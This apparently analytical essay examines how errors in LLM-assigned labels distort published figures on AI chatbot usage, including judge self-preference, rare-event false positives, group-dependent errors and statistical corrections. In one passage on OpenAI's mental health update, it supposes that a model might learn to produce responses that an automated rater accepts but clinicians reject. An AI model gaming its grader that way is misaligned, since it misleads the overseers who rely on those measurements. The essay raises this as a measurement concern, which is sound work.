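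If style causes the bias, hiding the author's name should not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8% of the bias. Removing the style should help a great deal. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed it by having ten recent models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, which left no prose to recognise. With authorship hidden, the models' preference for their own choices disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that discriminated poorly. Those two gave at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion to two adjacent scores.

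The true author made no difference, but the judge still rated selections higher when told they were its own. Those described as "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 4.5 for those described as the work of "another language model".

Other tests have found little favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, used leading models to grade answers that included their own and found no strong tendency for them to grade their own family more leniently.

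The risk depends on the label. Self-preference should have little effect on whether a chat is labelled as being about work or cooking, because that depends on the user's request. Labels for success, safety and reply quality are more exposed, because the rater is judging text in its own style and the prompt may tell it which model wrote the text. The studies suggest a bias of a few points for most models, with larger errors on some tasks. That would be tolerable when tracking a single company's trend, as long as the bias stayed constant, but not when comparing Claude's success as rated by Claude with ChatGPT's as rated by GPT.

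### The case for letting developers do it

Developers have a serious defence for rating chats with their own models. Only they hold the chats, so without their own ratings there would often be no figures at all. Using a competitor's model through its ordinary service would mean sending it private conversations, which users would rightly object to.

The defence applies mainly to users' chats. Anthropic's even-handedness test used prompts written for the test rather than users' chats, so GPT-5 could grade the replies. Anthropic has released the prompts and the grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test with another grader or a different definition of fairness.

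Even for private chats, a developer can use another company's model as the rater without an outside audit, by running an open-weight model in-house. That model might be a worse rater, but it would not be rating its own style. Running it on a sample of chats and publishing both success rates would show how much the official rate depends on the choice of rater. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

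## How do labelling errors change the conclusions drawn?

A bias of a few percentage points can make a published figure misleading or do no harm, depending on how common the category is and whether the errors fall evenly on the groups the figure compares.

As in the earlier table of 1,000 conversations, the reported share includes both the true cases that the rater catches and the items it flags by mistake. It equals $s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the true share, $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the false-positive rate (1 minus the specificity). When a category covers about half the items, missed cases and false alarms tend to offset each other. When it is rare, there are few cases to miss and many items to flag by mistake, so false alarms outnumber missed cases.

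### Counting rare cases

Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's users are in acute distress in a given week, or 1,500 in every million. A rater that catches 90% of them and correctly clears 99% of everyone else will flag 1,350 people who are in distress and 9,985 who aren't. The reported share is then 1.13%, more than seven times the true share, and only 12% of the people flagged are in distress.

Catching more of the real cases wouldn't help, since even a sensitivity of 100% would give an estimate of 1.15% when the true share is about 0.15%. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.015% before false alarms added no more than a tenth of the true share. To confirm a rate that low by hand, people would have to read about 20,000 harmless conversations and find that the rater had flagged none of them. The checks that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their usage classifiers cover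 100 to 150 chats each.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, around 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates significantly. It also said it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful proportion of real cases, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

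The estimates themselves limit how bad the false alarms can be. If 0.15% is simply the share of users whom the classifier flagged, its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.15%, so it is far more specific than the rater in the invented example. That still leaves a wide range of true shares:

| Sensitivity (assumed) | False-positive rate (assumed) | True share behind a reported 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
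| 50% | 0 | 0.30% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.17% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

OpenAI's announcement gives no sensitivity or false-positive rate for these classifiers, and no indication of whether the estimates already allow for false alarms. Unless the classifiers miss the great majority of cases, the true shares are well below 1%. But a later fall from 0.15% to 0.10% would be weak evidence of improvement, because one fewer false alarm per 2,000 users could produce it. OpenAI says future measurements may not be directly comparable with these.

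The share also depends on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts, a third of its figure for users, which is defined more narrowly. If a classifier labels messages one at a time, and a single flag is enough to count a user as distressed, people who write more are more likely to be flagged by mistake. At one false alarm per 100,000 messages, someone who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm that week, and someone who sends 200 has a 0.2% chance. A study using these flags could find that heavy users are ten times as likely to be in distress even if no users were.

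### Blurred differences and invented ones

Most of the questions that matter to governments are comparisons, between groups of people or between one year and the next. If the rater's error rates are the same in groups A and B, subtracting one reported share from the other gives

$$r_A - r_B = (s - f)(p_A - p_B)$$

Labelling errors shrink the true difference by the factor $s - f$ but keep its direction. With a sensitivity of 90% ($s = 0.90$) and a specificity of 99% ($f = 0.01$), the factor is 0.89, so a difference in percentage points shrinks by only 11%. A ratio can be distorted much more. If the true shares are 0.10% and 0.20%, the measured shares are 1.09% and 1.18%, so a doubling appears as an 8% increase.

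Labelling errors that differ between groups can create an apparent difference where there is none. Suppose that 20% of conversations are automated in both English and Hindi, and that the rater catches 90% of these in both languages. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the non-automated conversations in English and 10% in Hindi, the measured automation rates are 22% and 26%. With 10,000 conversations in each language, that gap is more than six times its standard error, and a larger sample would make the false difference look more certain.

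Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patients, about half of them on a new antibiotic, and three raters who read the patients' notes for adverse reactions. The drug's true effect on the log-odds of a reaction was 1.0, so it multiplied the odds by about 2.7.

| Rater's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
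| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate raters gave the worse estimates. One made the drug look much safer than it was, and the other made it look more dangerous.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that a model with 95% accuracy can bias a result by an arbitrary amount if its errors are related to the variables under study. For a simple difference between two equally large groups, errors on 5% of the items can move the gap by at most 10 percentage points. But many of the changes in the published series are smaller than that, including the 4-point fall in automation that Anthropic reported for late 2025.

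A small difference in labelling errors between groups can produce gaps as large as those companies report. For example, experienced Claude users had a success rate 5 percentage points higher than newer users. If Claude were 5 points more likely to record a success for experienced users, whether or not the conversation had succeeded, the whole gap would appear even if both groups succeeded equally often.

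Two versions of a product are also groups in this sense. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on severe mental health symptoms by 65% in real traffic. OpenAI uses the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the new version might have learned to give responses that an automated rater accepts but a clinician would object to. On hard mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated test recorded failures in 73% of the previous version's responses and 8% of the new one's. Clinicians who compared the new version with the older GPT-4o on hard conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new version. Because the two comparisons start from different models, we can't tell from them whether the automated rater was too generous. The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71–77% of responses.

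### Published findings with the labels swapped

Yang and Wang also replaced the original labels in two published studies with those of eight models. One study was a randomised trial of literacy lessons for 5,494 first and second graders in the United States, in which trained people had scored the children's essays. The original effect on writing about social studies was 0.44. The models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35, all of them significantly positive. Every model would therefore support the conclusion that the lessons work, but would understate the benefit to someone weighing it against the cost. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73) gave a fairly modest effect, while the model that came closest to the human estimate had a correlation of only 0.65.

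The second study concerned economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. Crowd workers' labels had shown that the network was more likely to link Russian officials to good news than to bad, by about 0.24 in predicted probability. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but labels from two of the eight gave the opposite one. One of those two disagreed with a model that had reproduced the result on about half of the news items, so the two models had evidently interpreted the task differently.

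Baumann and colleagues set out to measure how common such reversals are, which two studies can't show. They use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings. The name comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, but LLM hacking can also happen to someone who tries only one set-up in good faith.

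Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, which included party manifestos, tweets, news articles and open-ended survey answers. Eighteen models, from very small ones up to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how often a category occurs in two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran every test once with the human labels, whose result they treated as correct, and again with each set of model labels.

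A model's labels can lead to four kinds of error. The table defines them and gives the average rates for the best model, for one of the smallest, and for labels assigned at random.

| Error | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I: a significant difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Type II: no significant difference where the human labels show one | 32% | 59% | 93% |
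| Type S: a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |
| Type M: the right direction but the wrong size (average error in size) | 41% | 77% | – |

GPT-4o's overall risk of 31% is the average of its chance of error when there is no real difference (26%) and when there is one (32% + 4%). This average weights the two situations equally, so the rate would be different in a field that mostly tests true hypotheses. By this measure, the smallest models' labels led to barely better conclusions than random labels.

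GPT-4o's false positive rate of 26% is about five times the 5% that the significance test should allow. Random labels produced a rate close to 5%, because random errors shrink differences between groups and seldom create them. The excess suggests that the models' errors often differ between the groups being compared, as in the antibiotic simulation.

A researcher who wants a particular result can often get it by choosing among models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. The false positives are partly due to chance, because each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would yield at least one false positive 99% of the time. These figures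 measure how often a dishonest researcher could find a wrong result, not how often an honest one would reach one. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, the rate of false positives fell to about 70% and the rate of hidden differences to about 68%.

### What predicts a wrong conclusion?

The factors that Baumann and colleagues measured explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. Of that explained variation, 57% came from whether there was a significant difference to begin with, 21% from the task, 10% from how close the result lay to the significance threshold, and 8% from the model's accuracy on the task. Prompt design contributed very little.

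The risk of a wrong conclusion was as low as 5% for detecting humour, and above 65% for some models on political ideology, factual accuracy and the framing of an issue. Larger models reduced the risk, with diminishing returns. In the Llama family, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters cut it by about 14 percentage points, and going from 8 to 70 billion cut it by another 5. On one task, even some highly accurate labels, with an F1 score of 0.93, led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

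Agreement among the human coders did not predict the risk either. Baumann and colleagues conclude that high human agreement does not justify automating the labelling. I would give this result less weight than the others because they had removed the texts on which human coders disagreed. Agreement was therefore perfect on most of the tasks where they could calculate it, which left little variation to correlate with the risk.

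The risk was highest, at nearly 70%, when the human labels gave a p-value close to 0.05. *Language Model Hacking*, a commentary on this line of research, objects that the emphasis on significance tests sometimes distracts from the core issue. The objection seems right for these borderline cases. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, this counts as a false positive, although the two estimates may be almost identical. Labels from a second team of human coders would also move many such results across the 0.05 threshold. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the human-based results are only estimates, and report that the risks stayed largely stable when they allowed for this.

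Errors in size don't depend on any threshold, and they were also common. When GPT-4o's labels and the human labels both showed a difference in the same direction, the size estimated from GPT-4o's labels was within 10% of the size from the human labels only 2.7% of the time.

### Fourteen papers, relabelled

In *Data Annotation with Large Language Models* (2025), Eddie Yang and three colleagues tested published results, whereas Baumann and colleagues had generated many of their hypotheses by splitting texts on keywords. Yang's team took 14 studies from five leading political science journals, had 15 models relabel the texts, and re-ran the original analyses. According to *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, a reader's published notes on the paper, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original labels, and from 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models.

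A companion note to the paper, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, explains that in 37% of cases, the estimate based on a model's labels differed from the original in sign or statistical significance. The standard deviation of the estimates was 1.9 times their mean. If the estimates for a single result followed a bell curve with that spread, about 30% of them would have the opposite sign from their mean.

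Low alphas are partly due to rare categories, where chance agreement is high and a few disagreements lower alpha sharply. The estimates are still suspect, because false positives distort them most when a category is rare.

The 37% measures how often the conclusion changed, which can differ from how often the language model was wrong. Yang (2025) noted when announcing the paper that some of the original labels came from supervised models, which learn from hand-labelled examples. In those cases the re-analysis compared two models' labels.

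### Do the original labels deserve to count as truth?

Nakamura and colleagues have the best evidence that human coders often disagree. Three doctoral students in political science independently applied the same written codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 studies, without discussing difficult cases. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where any two of them agreed on 53% of speeches, about as often as two coin tosses match. The students had no training on the codebooks, so a professional coding team would probably do better.

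Specialists also disagreed, especially on texts on which the models disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists for two of the studies and gave them, for each study, the ten texts on which the 13 models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group and 60% of the time on the second. A vague codebook caused at least some of the disagreement. In a study of how officials discuss an adversary's domestic politics, clearer rules raised the three students' agreement from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64.

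This can be consistent with the finding that human agreement doesn't predict the risk of a wrong conclusion, because Nakamura and colleagues compared easy and hard texts, while Baumann and colleagues compared whole tasks after discarding many of the hard texts.

If the codebook doesn't determine the right label for some texts, the share of texts in a category has no single correct value. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, calculated by counting every ambiguous text first as outside the category and then as inside it. If 370 of 1,000 chats are clearly automated, 480 clearly aren't and 150 are ambiguous, the automated share lies between 37% and 52%. This range accurately reflects the uncertainty about the level, but it overstates the uncertainty about a trend because it allows all the ambiguous chats to be counted as automated in one year and as not automated in the next.

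Language models may sometimes code texts more accurately than people do. Benoit (2025) reports that language models' estimates of the positions in coalition agreements fitted standard models of how governments form better than hand-coded estimates did. The better fit is some evidence of accuracy, but language models are trained on a great deal of political science, so their estimates may reflect the theory as well as the content of the agreements.

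Human labels are therefore a poor standard for judging a model's answer on a single difficult text. This makes the 31% and 37% less reliable as error rates, but it doesn't account for the disagreement among the models. When two models' labels produce opposite signs for the same result, at least one of them is wrong, regardless of who coded the original. The same applies to the 68.3% of real differences that some set-up could reverse. Even if the human result was mistaken, the choice of set-up still decided the conclusion.

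### From political texts to chat logs

Some of these results probably overstate the danger for monitoring AI. Baumann and colleagues' best model, GPT-4o, is now several generations old, and Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Political science categories also tend to be subtle. Yang's team and the agreement studies described earlier found that models do best when the evidence is explicit in the text, as it usually is for whether a chat is about work.

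Monitoring is more exposed to labelling errors in other ways. A political scientist with 2,000 speeches has to worry about whether a result is significant, but a company with a million conversations will find almost any difference significant, including one caused entirely by the rater. Researchers outside the companies can often relabel political texts, as all these teams did, but they can't relabel private chats. The closest equivalent to these studies in research on AI's effects is the work on job exposure, where the estimated effect on employment also depended on which model did the rating.

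Governments are also likely to ask for comparisons of rare events across groups that write differently, which combines both problems. Suppose 0.10% of both teenagers and adults are in distress, and a classifier catches 90% of cases. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.15% of teenagers and 0.05% of adults, because teenagers joke more about homework killing them. The reported shares would be 0.24% and 0.14%, so teenagers would appear about 70% more likely to be in distress, even though the classifier is more than 99.8% accurate in both groups.

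## Can the errors be corrected with a small human-coded sample?

Researchers can have people code a small part of the material a model has labelled, use that sample to estimate the model's errors, and correct the published figure for them. Epidemiologists have long handled imperfect medical tests this way, and since 2023 statisticians and social scientists have developed versions for machine-made labels. The methods need little arithmetic and differ mainly in what they assume about the coded sample. Those assumptions are hard to meet with private chats.

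### Running the error formula backwards

The earlier formula for the reported share, $r = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$, can be solved for the true share $p$, given the rater's sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$. The result is an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this correction was originally used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to models that grade other models' answers.

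Suppose the 1,000 conversations in the earlier table were a random sample from a million, and the model labeled 52% of the million automated. In the table, $s$ = 0.889 and $f$ = 0.182, so the corrected share is (0.520 − 0.182) / (0.889 − 0.182), or 47.8%.

The method assumes that the rater makes errors at the same rates in the coded sample as everywhere else. The true share can differ, so a company could in principle measure the error rates on public chats and apply them to private ones.

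The formula works badly when the reported share is close to the false-positive rate, which is the usual situation for rare categories. In the example of acute distress, the true share was 0.15% and the rater reported 1.13%. With the exact error rates, the formula recovers 0.15%. Small mistakes about the specificity (1 − $f$) change the answer drastically:

| Specificity used in the correction | Corrected share (truth: 0.15%) |
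|---|---|
| 99.1% | 0.26% |
| 99.0% (correct) | 0.15% |
| 98.9% | 0.04% |
| 98.8% | −0.07% |

Underestimating the specificity by 0.1 percentage points cuts the estimate to a quarter of the true share, and underestimating it by 0.2 points makes the estimate negative. People would have to check about 10,000 harmless cases to measure specificity with a standard error of 0.1 points, and more than half a million to bring the standard error of the corrected share down to a tenth of the share itself.

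Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, and estimated the model's error rates from 164 pairs. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the study set the corrected share to zero when the reported share was below 3.2%. With only three errors in 94 pairs, the true false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%. A reported share of 5% would be corrected to about 2%, but the true share could be zero or more than 4%. The study's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, but readers would not see it in a corrected figure published without an interval.

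If a rater flags nothing, there are no flags to correct, and its count could be zero whether failures are rare or common. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that monitors AI agents carrying out transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch.

Correcting a comparison between groups with error rates measured in only one of them can widen a false gap. In the earlier example, the true share was 20% in both English and Hindi, but the reported shares were 22% and 26% because the rater had a higher false-positive rate in Hindi. If a researcher measures the error rates only in English and uses them to correct both figures, the English estimate becomes 20% and the Hindi estimate 24.7%. The false gap grows from 4 points to 4.7 because the formula divides by $s - f$, which magnifies any error it doesn't remove.

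*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with two models answering exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's $s - f$ was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends measuring $s - f$ separately for everything being compared, which requires much of the labour that sharing would save.

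### Subtracting the model's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. It takes the model's average over all the material and subtracts the model's average error on a human-coded random sample:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

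Here $\hat Y$ is the model's label (1 for automated, 0 for not), $Y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of conversations that only the model labelled, and $n$ is the number that people coded as well. In the table, the model labelled 50% of conversations as automated and the human labelled 45%, so the average error is 5 points. Subtracting this from the model's 52% share over the million gives a corrected share of 47%.

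The human codes alone give an estimate of 45%. But the model labeled 50% of the coded sample as automated, compared with 52% of the million conversations, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few automated conversations. The correction adjusts the 45% estimate for this difference.

The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{var}(\hat Y - Y)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{var}(\hat Y)}{N}}$$

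The second term is negligible with a million conversations. In the coded sample, the error was +1 in 100 conversations, −1 in 50 and 0 in the other 850. The variance of the error is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475, which gives a margin of 2.4 points. The human codes alone have a variance of 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475, which gives a margin of 3.1 points. Without the model, people would have to code about 1,680 conversations to get a margin of 2.4 points.

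| Method | Automated share | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 52.0% | 0.1, ignoring bias |
| 1,000 human codes alone | 45.0% | 3.1 |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | 47.8% | 3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 47.0% | 2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 46.4% | 2.2 |

Rogan and Gladen's formula is no more precise here than the human codes alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this formula in large samples. The formula is more useful when the error rates have to come from another source.

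The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023). It starts from the human share and adds a fraction, $\lambda$, of the difference between the model's share in the full dataset and its share in the coded sample. In this example the best $\lambda$ is 0.7, so the estimate is 45% + 0.7 × 2 points. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is the human share alone, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the same as in the basic method.

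Tuning matters because the basic correction can be worse than ignoring the model. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, this happens when the model's labels vary too much relative to how closely they follow the human ones. The distress classifier is an extreme case, because the variance of its errors is nearly seven times that of the true labels. The basic correction would therefore give a margin of error 2.6 times as wide as using human codes alone. Tuning prevents this, but the model's labels then narrow the margin by only about 5% compared with human codes alone. A random sample of 1,000 users would also contain only one or two people in distress.

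*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probabilities can make corrections based on a small human-coded sample more efficient. A conversation that the model gives a 51% probability of being automated gets the same label as one it gives 99%, although the first label is much more likely to be wrong.

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the coded sample comes from the same population as the rest of the conversations, and that the model's labels don't depend on the coded sample. A team breaks the second assumption if it rewrites its prompt until the model agrees with the coded conversations and then uses the same conversations to estimate the remaining error. This error estimate will be too small, so the team needs a fresh coded sample for the correction.

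Correcting a trend requires a human-coded sample from each period. If a company codes 1,000 random conversations now and another 1,000 in three months, each corrected share has a margin of 2.4 points, and the change between them has a margin of 2.4 × √2, or 3.4 points. Anthropic reported a 4-point fall in automation in late 2025, which would only just have been distinguishable from no change with this much human coding. A one-point margin on the change would take about 11,300 coded conversations in each period. Reusing the first sample for both periods would save coding, but it would subtract the same 5 points from both figures and leave the change uncorrected.

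### Correcting a comparison or a regression

Many findings relate a label to something else, such as how long a person has used Claude. Ludwig and colleagues' general framework for such findings distinguishes between prediction problems, such as forecasting share prices from headlines, and estimation problems, in which the label stands in for a measurement somebody could make by reading each text carefully. Monitoring AI's effects is an estimation problem. The researchers prove that uncorrected labels are safe for every possible analysis only if they reproduce the careful measurement exactly.

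When the label is the outcome in a linear regression, the bias in a coefficient equals the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variables. To correct this bias, the researcher runs the regression on the model's labels to get $\hat\beta$, regresses the model's errors on the same variables in the human-coded sample to get $\hat\lambda$, and reports $\hat\beta - \hat\lambda$.

If Claude overrated success by 6 points for experienced users and by 2 points for newer ones, correcting for this would shrink the 5-point gap in their success rates to 1 point. If people had coded 500 conversations from each group and disagreed with Claude on 15% of them, the margin of error on the corrected gap would be nearly 5 points either way. The correction removes the bias, but a real gap of 5 points would be hard to confirm with a sample that size.

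Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a more flexible method, design-based supervised learning. It gives every text a corrected pseudo-label:

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

The prediction $\hat g_i$ comes from a separate program, trained on the human-coded texts to predict the human label from the language model's label and anything else known about the text. The program never predicts the label of a text it was trained on. The indicator $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded text $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researcher would choose a text like it for coding.

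Suppose people code 100 of 10,000 texts at random, so $\pi$ is 0.01. If the program predicts 0.8 for a text and the human label is 0, the pseudo-label is 0.8 + 100 × (0 − 0.8), or −79.2. An uncoded text with the same prediction keeps 0.8 as its pseudo-label. A value of −79.2 makes no sense as a label for one text, but it also corrects for the errors in the 99 or so similar texts that nobody checked. Averages and regressions calculated from the pseudo-labels are therefore correct on average. If $\hat g$ is the model's own label and every text has the same chance of selection, the average of the pseudo-labels is the basic prediction-powered estimate.

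The guarantee holds however bad the model's labels are, provided the researcher knows $\pi$ for every text and $\pi$ is never zero. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a regression on 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, their method reduced the typical error by 14% compared with human codes alone, and by 31% when the language model was given five worked examples.

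How much the correction improves on human codes alone depends on the model's accuracy. Egami and colleagues used 100 human codes to estimate the share of misinformation in a collection that the model labelled with 78% accuracy. The uncorrected share was off by 9 percentage points. The typical error was 5.0 points with human codes alone and 4.3 with the correction. On a hate speech collection, where the model's accuracy was 36%, the correction barely improved on human codes alone (3.6 points against 3.7).

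Confidence-driven inference, from Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, tries to spend the human coding where it helps most. The model labels each text and then says how likely its label is to be right. A second program learns from the texts coded so far how stated confidence relates to actual error, and gives texts that the model has probably mislabelled a higher chance of human coding. For a share, the estimate is

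$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\lambda \hat Y_i + (Y_i - \lambda \hat Y_i)\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

where $N$ now counts all the texts. Dividing by $\pi_i$ undoes the deliberate oversampling of difficult texts, and $\lambda$ is the same tuning fraction as before.

Gligorić and colleagues used human codes to correct GPT-4o's labels for politeness, attitudes to global warming and the political lean of news articles. With their tuned correction, 500 human-coded texts gave estimates as precise as about 650 or more would have given without the model, for all five quantities they estimated. An untuned correction, with texts chosen at random, was equivalent to between about 415 and 800 human-coded texts, and for two of the quantities it was less precise than using the 500 human codes alone. The model's labels without any correction gave a global warming effect in the wrong direction,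 although its agreement with human coders was higher on that task than on the others (a kappa of 0.57).

Unequal chances of selection also help with rare categories, but only partly. In the distress example, the rater flags 11,335 of every million users, and 1,350 of them are in distress. If people check 1,000 of the flagged users, they can estimate the 1,350 to within about 230. The 150 users whom the rater missed are scattered among the other 988,665. Checking 1,000 of those would most likely find none, and there could still be nearly 3,000 missed cases per million. Checking flagged users therefore gives a good minimum for the number in distress but little information about the maximum.

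### How the corrections perform in practice

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies on the tasks they had used to measure wrong conclusions. They combined three ways of choosing texts for human coding (at random, by lowest model confidence, or by predicted error) with three ways of using the codes (alone, mixed with the model's labels, or mixed and then corrected). For remedies that used model labels, they also tried three ways of picking the model. The correction methods were design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference.

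With 100 human-coded texts and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to between 30% and 38%, even though some of the tasks had thousands of texts. Confidence-driven inference brought the rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human-coded texts. But the corrections also missed real differences far more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

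With 1,000 human codes and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, compared with 31% to 50% for uncorrected model labels. At that sample size, human codes alone also gave the best trade-off between false positives and missed differences. How the texts were chosen made little difference, so the gains from confidence-based selection may not apply widely. Models' stated confidence often matched their accuracy poorly in these tasks.

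Baumann and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritize human coding over sophisticated models. This seems right for testing hypotheses on a few thousand texts, but it's a weaker argument against correcting model errors in monitoring.

Correction leads to more missed differences partly because it removes false precision. The uncorrected mixture treats every model label as a genuine observation, so its standard errors are too small and many differences appear significant whether or not they are real. The corrected estimate has a margin of error that reflects the actual uncertainty, which is wide with only 100 human codes. Counting a missed difference as a wrong conclusion makes sense for a study that must decide whether an effect exists, but a government tracking a share over time would be better off knowing that the figure is uncertain.

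The tasks were also small. None had more than 10,000 texts, and in some of Baumann and colleagues' tasks, people had coded as much as 70% of them. Model labels add little when people have coded most of the material. With the error rates in the table of 1,000 conversations, the basic correction gives a better estimate than 1,000 human codes alone only if the model labels at least 2,500 other conversations. A company with millions of chats has far more than that.

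Ludwig and colleagues found correction more worthwhile when they measured the size of the error instead of counting significant results. They drew 5,000 congressional bills, revealed the human topic labels for 250, and estimated how topics related to traits such as the sponsor's party. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, trait, prompt and model, using four models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-mini. Uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. Corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and their confidence intervals contained the right value about as often as they should. Their average error was always smaller than with the 250 human labels alone. As few as 125 labels gave similar results.

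Correction also makes the choice of model matter much less. Ludwig and colleagues note that corrected estimates all measure the same quantity, whatever model or prompt produced the labels, so researchers gain less by trying several and reporting the most convenient result. For the same reason, correction deals with annotator drift. Labels from Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave automated shares of 49% and 45% for the same conversations. Correcting both figures with a random human-coded sample from that month would have moved them towards the same value. Pooling raters can't replace this correction, because any error the raters share would remain.

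The corrected estimates are all estimates of the share that the human coders would have reported if they had read everything. OpenAI's coders barely agreed about the quality of an interaction, so a correction based on their labels would reproduce their inconsistency, even though its margin of error would look acceptable.

Software is not an obstacle. Fang and colleagues list free packages for several of these methods, including postpi for R and ppi_py for Python.

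### Who would read the chats?

All the guarantees require that every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of being in the coded sample. No published check on private chats meets that condition. Anthropic used feedback chats and OpenAI used a sample from WildChat, so ordinary conversations had no chance of being selected. Even a random sample of 150 conversations, with the error rates in the table, would leave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on a corrected share.

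Rogan and Gladen's formula requires only that the rater's error rates be the same in the human-coded sample and in the data being measured. But a rater that is accurate on WildChat conversations may be less accurate on chats written by teenagers or in Hindi, and someone has to read some of those chats to find out.

A company could ask a random sample of users for permission to have coders read their conversations. If 20% agreed, and the model overstated automation by 5 points in their conversations and by 9 points in everybody else's, the correction would subtract 5 points instead of the correct 8.2. The published share would remain 3.2 points too high however many conversations the coders read. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donated histories have the same weakness, because participants chose to sell their chats.

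For some labels, users could do the coding themselves. Anthropic already links survey answers to the respondents' chats, and a company could ask a random selection of users, right after a conversation, whether it was for work or whether the answer turned out to be right. Users know more about these questions than any coder, and no one else would have to read the chats. The sample would still miss people who ignore the question, and the approach is much less suitable for measuring distress or dependence.

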